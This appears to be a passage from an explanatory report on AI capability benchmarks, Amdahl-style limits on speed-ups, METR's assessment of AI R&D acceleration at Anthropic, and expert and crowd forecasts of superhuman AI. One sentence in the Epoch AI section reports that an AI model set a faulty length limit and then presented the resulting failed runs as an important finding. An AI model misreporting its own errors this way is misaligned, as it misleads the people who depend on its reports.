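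Brand and Burnham also point to the longer human working times on RLI. The July results make this less convincing, because agents were no less successful on projects that had taken freelancers longer. Models finished some hours-long illustration and programming jobs in minutes but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. METR's time horizon rests on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. This holds for software tasks but not for RLI's broader mix of projects.

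Both tests are more clearly defined than real work, because the agent receives all the instructions at once and never has to ask what the client meant or find the right file among hundreds. GDPval is also slightly too easy in places. About 5% of its tasks concern a period that has since passed, such as the energy market in early 2025, so a model can look up what happened. Brand and Burnham expect that even if models scored perfectly, people would still plan, delegate and check the work, much as programmers now do with coding agents.

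In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's own work, including planning research and designing graphics. Their output met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece. In a pilot experiment, Astra set a length limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

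Epoch AI removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and the institute now partly automates that work. An output that meets 65% of the requirements saves limited time, because someone still has to find and fix the mistakes. Once nearly every output is acceptable, people can hand over the task. AI's effect on a company can therefore lag behind AI's test scores for years and then catch up quickly.

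### From faster work to more output

Programmers adopted AI early. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for 4.5% of all public commits (saved sets of changes) on the code-sharing site GitHub, or 2.6 million a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The number of commits doesn't measure how much useful software they produce. Hong and colleagues note that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than the list of benchmarks on which it beats people.

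OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work shifted between services as AI improved, rather than simply shrinking. AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours, but this doesn't show that AI creates work, because clients who want AI may have had bigger projects to begin with. Still, the findings show why a 41% score on past projects doesn't imply a 41% fall in demand for freelancers.

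Even where AI makes part of a job much faster, total output may rise only a little. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. Suppose a job takes one unit of time. A share $s$ of it can't be accelerated, and AI makes the rest $k$ times as fast. The job now takes $s + (1-s)/k$, so the overall speed-up is

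$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/k}$$

If a tenth of the work can't be accelerated, making the rest 1,000 times as fast gives $1/(0.1 + 0.9/1{,}000)$, or 9.9.

| Share that can't be accelerated | Overall speed-up if the rest is 10 times as fast | If the rest is 1,000 times as fast | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

If AI can't speed up half of a company's work, doing the other half 1,000 times as fast would be only slightly better than doing it 10 times as fast. So even if Wang's "1000x" were true of a system's speed at thinking, the companies using it might only double their output.

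Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applied similar reasoning to Anthropic's code. If other work is a strict bottleneck and used to take half of everyone's time, faster coding can at most double the amount of code, provided nobody writes useless code. A larger increase would suggest that AI had sped up the other work too. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions, and the condition about useless code is hard to meet now that code is so easy to produce.

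Low output therefore doesn't prove low ability. It can still refute the version of Musk's claim that compares total intellectual work, since that version is about how much work AI completes, whatever the reason for the shortfall. But the version about hard problems could still be true, because a system might be able to outdo organised humanity on any question even if its owners use it only for routine tasks such as writing emails.

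A company that blames a bottleneck for AI's small effect has a weaker argument when the slow step is itself intellectual work. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has said human code review became its constraint as Claude wrote more of the code. If Claude could review code as reliably as the engineers, and they trusted it to, this delay would largely disappear. Waiting for the results of a drug trial is different, because it delays human scientists just as much.

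The formula also assumes a fixed mix of work. People can change what they do, for example by running more simulations and fewer physical experiments once simulations take less effort. Over time, this lets them gain more from AI than the formula predicts from their old mix of work.

### Research inside Anthropic

Anthropic should be one of the first companies to benefit from AI, because its staff use new models before customers do and much of their work is programming. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside AI companies.

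In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised this work. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and the RLI judge shows how much an AI's rating of AI work can differ from a person's. The percentage also depends on what counts as work. If Claude runs thousands of small experiments that nobody would otherwise have tried, its share rises even though people do as much as before.

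Taken at face value, a 26% share implies only a modest gain in speed. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go $1/0.74$, or about 1.35, times as fast. Any further gain would have to come from helping people with the other 74%. Anthropic had found no sustained twofold speed-up that it could attribute to AI.

METR then examined Anthropic from August to October, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews. It published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Taking other evidence into account, METR estimated that the current pace was about twice the earlier one, but would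 not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and called that number very uncertain. If 80% is right, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists people and so far does little of the research on its own.

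Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so improvement in judgement may have been slower. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast.

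Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than they should need to. That judgement is still the best evidence available from inside a frontier company, because METR saw results for unreleased models. Without those results, one could still argue that capability had jumped once, with no lasting change of pace.

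Employees reported much larger effects. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. In an experiment it published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. But the employees could be right about their own tasks. If AI speeds up 45% of the work 12-fold and leaves the rest unchanged, for example because everyone has to wait for training runs, the formula gives an overall speed-up of 1.7.

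Anthropic's safety policy sets a doubling of progress as a threshold for stronger precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the company's August report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 a few days later, it estimated the acceleration at 1.88 times (interval 1.62 to 2.28) and maintained that using the model did not double its overall progress.

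In thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz objects that an interval reaching above 2 can't rule out a doubling. According to the same article, the day after the release Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold after all. The policy covers progress the company observes or expects, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models.

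If contributions simply add up, a doubling of the pace of progress would mean that AI contributes as much as Anthropic's researchers. At 1.7 times the pace with people alone, AI would contribute 0.7 out of 1.7, or 41% of the total. With the parallelisation penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$ from earlier sections, a 1.7-fold pace needs 2.9 times the research effort, so AI's share of the effort would already be 65%.

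Neither percentage shows what AI could do alone. People chose the research directions and decided which results to believe, and the same AI systems might have achieved very little without those people. AI research is also an unusually favourable field for AI, because much of the work is easy to test.

### Comparing power instead of intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that comparisons should start with power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. The human brain has hardly changed in tens of thousands of years, so, like Chollet, they attribute most of what people can do to technology and institutions. AI adds to these, so they think a fair comparison is between AI and people who use AI and have the support of all their organisations.

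Measuring AI's power therefore requires more than test scores. A system that beats every person on written tests has little power if it can't sign contracts, own machines or persuade a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep most of that power by deciding what AI may do. They also expect the effects of AI to take decades, because companies have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign whole buildings around them.

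They made a testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections, because the world's unpredictability limits how accurate any forecast can be. This has held up so far. The best AI systems have roughly caught up with teams of skilled forecasters but have not clearly passed them.

People who expect superintelligence reply, much as Yudkowsky did to Chollet, that intelligence produced the technology and institutions. If AI can do science and coordinate large projects, it can build its own versions of them, and it may do so faster because it can copy a working organisation as easily as a file. A new company staffed by AI agents would also have no existing operations to redesign.

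*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes one way this could happen. An AI company first uses its agents for its own research, so it doesn't have to wait for banks and hospitals to adopt them. Later, far more capable systems design robots and factories, and governments let these expand quickly in special economic zones. The acceleration at Anthropic resembles the first step, but there is no comparable evidence for the later steps, which depend on mines, power stations and official permission.

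Narayanan and Kapoor's argument describes 2026 well. Human institutions give humanity most of its power, and AI systems rely on them completely. The argument is weaker as a forecast, because an AI that could run institutions would remove the difference it depends on. Slow adoption by existing companies is also poor evidence of what new companies built around AI could do.

One could compare the power of people and AI directly by asking how each would manage without the other. People ran a global civilisation without language models until a few years ago. If people stopped working, data centres would probably lose electricity within days or weeks, and nobody would replace their chips. A group of AI systems that earned its own income, maintained its own hardware and kept running for years without human help would be evidence of independent power, unlike a high test score.

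## Surveys and forecasts of superhuman AI

Nobody has seen an AI outperform a whole research field, so any date for this is a forecast. A survey of such forecasts measures what people believe rather than what a model can do. Surveys are useful here mainly because researchers have asked similar people about different definitions of superhuman AI, and some of the answers are decades apart.

### Every task and every occupation

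AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports the October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Some gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others gave dates for the "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. AI Impacts told respondents to consider what would be feasible, regardless of adoption, and to ignore jobs that inherently require a human, such as serving on a jury.

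The combined forecast put a 50% chance on every task by 2047 and on every occupation by 2116. (These are the years in which the average of the individual probabilities reaches 50%, so they aren't the median respondent's dates.)

The order of these dates makes little sense. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. For any year $y$, a consistent forecaster should therefore have

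$$P(\text{every occupation by } y) \geq P(\text{every task by } y)$$

Full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the forecasts put it 69 years later.

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that AI Impacts randomly assigned participants to answer one of the two questions, so the gap doesn't mean that any individual gave contradictory answers. Random assignment also makes the survey an experiment on wording, and with 774 people in the occupations group, chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

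The order of the questions may explain part of the gap between the two groups' forecasts. Before forecasting full automation, the occupations group had to estimate when machines could replace lorry drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may think full automation is further off than someone who has only read the phrase "every task". The word "task" may also lead people to think of short, separate pieces of work and overlook the effort of fitting them together, although the definition doesn't exclude that effort.

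In September 2026 AI Impacts published a new edition of its survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The researchers had answered in December 2024, before GPT-5 and all the results of 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the new edition's dates as 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation, and reports that the survey team considers the reason for the gap unclear. The 2016 survey's date for occupations, shown below, comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which gave it as 122 years from 2016.

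| Year of survey | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The every-task date has moved earlier each time. An unbiased forecaster should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier, so this pattern suggests the older dates were too late. But the evidence is weak, because there were only three revisions and the groups of forecasters changed.

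The sample may also bias the dates in either direction. About 10% of those invited in 2024 replied, and researchers at frontier companies were probably underrepresented because they now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used. On the other hand, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about their field. Neither problem explains the gap between the two wordings, since both groups came from the same sample.

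AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that news reports cited the earlier date, from the every-task question, far more often than the later one. It combines the answers to both questions into a single estimate. This avoids choosing a headline figure, but it averages answers from people who seem to have imagined different things.

Forecasters don't always give earlier dates for easier definitions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of researchers on when machines would "collectively" do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That threshold is much easier to meet than one covering every task, yet the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of meeting it by 2060, almost the same year as the every-task forecasts of 2016 and 2022. Respondents may be reacting more to the general idea of human-level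 AI than to the exact threshold.

### Panels, crowds and models

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and skilled forecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of its survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute defines AGI as a system that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

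The condition makes the date look earlier than it is. Someone who holds both of the experts' median views gives AGI by 2050 a probability of

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

An unconditional 50% requires the conditional probability to reach $0.5/0.8$, or 62.5%, which happens some time after 2050.

Predicting what panelists will say also differs from predicting what will happen. In an earlier survey, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario had best matched events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* first presented this as a 23% probability of the scenario, and the institute corrected it after a critic objected. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, and therefore that most would not, would also answer 23%.

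Metaculus avoids relying on a panel's judgement by listing tests. Its question on "weakly general" AI requires one system that can do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, at the standard of a former competition called the Loebner Prize;
- score at least 90% on a set of ambiguous sentences that need common sense;
- beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American school exam, with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
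- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

In July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed a median date of August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI. This date may depend less on AI's ability than on the question's criteria. The system must pass a Turing test of the type used for the Loebner Prize, which no longer runs, and must have trained on fewer than ten SAT exams. A model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than that.

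Its question on the first "general" AI system requires a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to identify the machine, high scores in many academic subjects and on interview-level programming problems, and a robot that can assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. A system could reason better than every physicist and still fail this definition because its robot could not assemble the car. The forecast date in the July list was October 2032. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog reported a median of February 2033 on 4 September.

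The AI Futures Project forecasts a sequence of milestones. An *automated coder* is so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its programmers than stop using AI to write code. A *superhuman AI researcher* can take over AI research, and a *top-expert-dominating AI* can automate all white-collar work. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August the project moved its dates slightly earlier again.

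The forecasts moved much further in November, mainly because METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes the project's new forecasts. All its forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given such a fast acceleration only about a 4% chance. Mowshowitz thinks it somewhat less likely than not that one will arrive in 2027.

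Readers can also easily mistake one statistic for another in the project's forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complains that several newspapers exaggerated the change in the project's forecast by comparing its old most likely year with its new median. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the other 47% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030.

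| Forecast and date | What AI must do | Compared with | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply | Human workers | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | Human workers | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional | 2050 among experts, if it arrives before 2100 |
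| Metaculus, "weakly general", July 2026 | Four tests | Mostly ordinary people and students | 2028 |
| Metaculus, "general", September 2026 | Conversation, written tests and a robot task | Mostly ordinary people | 2033 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | All white-collar work | Top experts | About the start of 2028 |

### Differences in wording and differences about the world

Differences in wording account for most of the 56 years between the two AI Impacts dates, because AI Impacts divided the respondents at random. They probably also account for most of the four years between the two Metaculus questions, because many of the same people forecast both and only the later one requires a robot.

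The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a later date than AI Impacts' respondents gave for AI that can do every task, and the difference in definitions can't explain this. The institute's definition leaves out jobs that are mostly physical, which should make it easier to meet. Its experts also answered more than a year later, after AI had improved a great deal. The two groups must differ in their expectations or in how they react to a question.

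Differences in definition explain almost none of the gap of more than 20 years between the forecasts of those experts and the AI Futures Project, because an AI that could automate all white-collar work at the level of top experts would also meet the institute's definition. They mainly disagree about whether AI will soon speed up its own development enough to compress decades of progress into a few years.

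Changing one assumption can move a forecast of superintelligence by more than a year. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well models choose which experiments to run, and it found Claude Opus 5.5 better at this than its human experts. Putting that result and its recent trend into the AI Futures Model moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028, with the rest of the model unchanged. Both dates use the project's definition of superintelligence, which is relative to the best individuals. TasteVal's tasks were easy to check and gave quick feedback, so the result may overstate how well AI chooses experiments in a real laboratory.

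Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts rely too heavily on benchmarks. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the AI 2027 scenario or an extension of METR's trend implies. He uses little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration that changed the project's forecast. Comparable records from both companies could narrow this disagreement, but more data about AI would not reconcile the answers to AI Impacts' two questions.

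People can also disagree widely when they answer the same question. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of US adults and 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. The second comparison is partly about different jobs, since many of the staff write software, unlike many other workers. Staff also see unreleased models, which might make them better informed, but they chose to work at a company whose success depends on rapid progress.

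Some of the disagreement is about current AI rather than the future. Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in the first days of October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said AGI already existed. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Another 5.9%, or about six people, said superintelligence existed. The respondents either knew different things about current systems or disagreed about how wide "a wide range" is, and the poll can't establish which of them were right.

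Some forecasts can be tested against events. In a 2025 survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. The Riemann proof of November 2026 favours the higher estimate. But Claude worked with a professional number theorist on the proof, so whether it counts as AI solving the problem depends on how the question is worded.

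### Humanity as the reference group

All the definitions in the table compare AI with individual workers, students or experts. In a survey in 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about something stronger, machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions", though this still compares AI with each person separately. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within 30 years.

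Full automation of labour comes closest to the version of Musk's claim that compares total output. It covers all the work people do for pay, including managing other people, so enough copies of an AI that achieved it could in principle run whole organisations. But AI Impacts asked only whether machines could do each occupation, not whether there would be enough of them to produce more than humanity does, or whether they could solve problems that organised humanity can't.

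Musk has repeatedly given dates for both individuals and humanity:

| When he spoke | AI smarter than any one person | AI smarter than everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020, *The New York Times* | "Vastly smarter than humans" in under five years | No date |
| March 2024, on X | Probably in 2025 | Probably by 2029 |
| December 2024, on X | Increasingly likely by the end of 2025 | "Maybe" by 2027 or 2028, and about 100% likely by 2030 |
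| January 2026, at Davos | Perhaps in 2026, and no later than 2027 | Probably by 2030 or 2031 |

Forecasts that AI would surpass individual humans by dates now past were wrong on any ordinary reading. In October 2025, the best AI agent completed only 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects successfully, and Musk himself treated the milestone as still to come at Davos. His dates for AI to surpass humanity as a whole haven't arrived yet, but they have also slipped. In December 2024 he was almost certain of 2030, and by January 2026 he thought 2030 or 2031 only probable.

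Between March 2024 and January 2026, his forecast date for AI smarter than any individual human became one to two years later, so the predicted event came little or no closer in almost two years. That is a reason to discount his latest dates, but not to assume that the event is far away. If AI did become smarter than any individual in 2027, his March 2024 forecast would have been two years too early. AI Impacts' 2047 date for every task might have been much further off, depending on how much physical work "smarter" includes.
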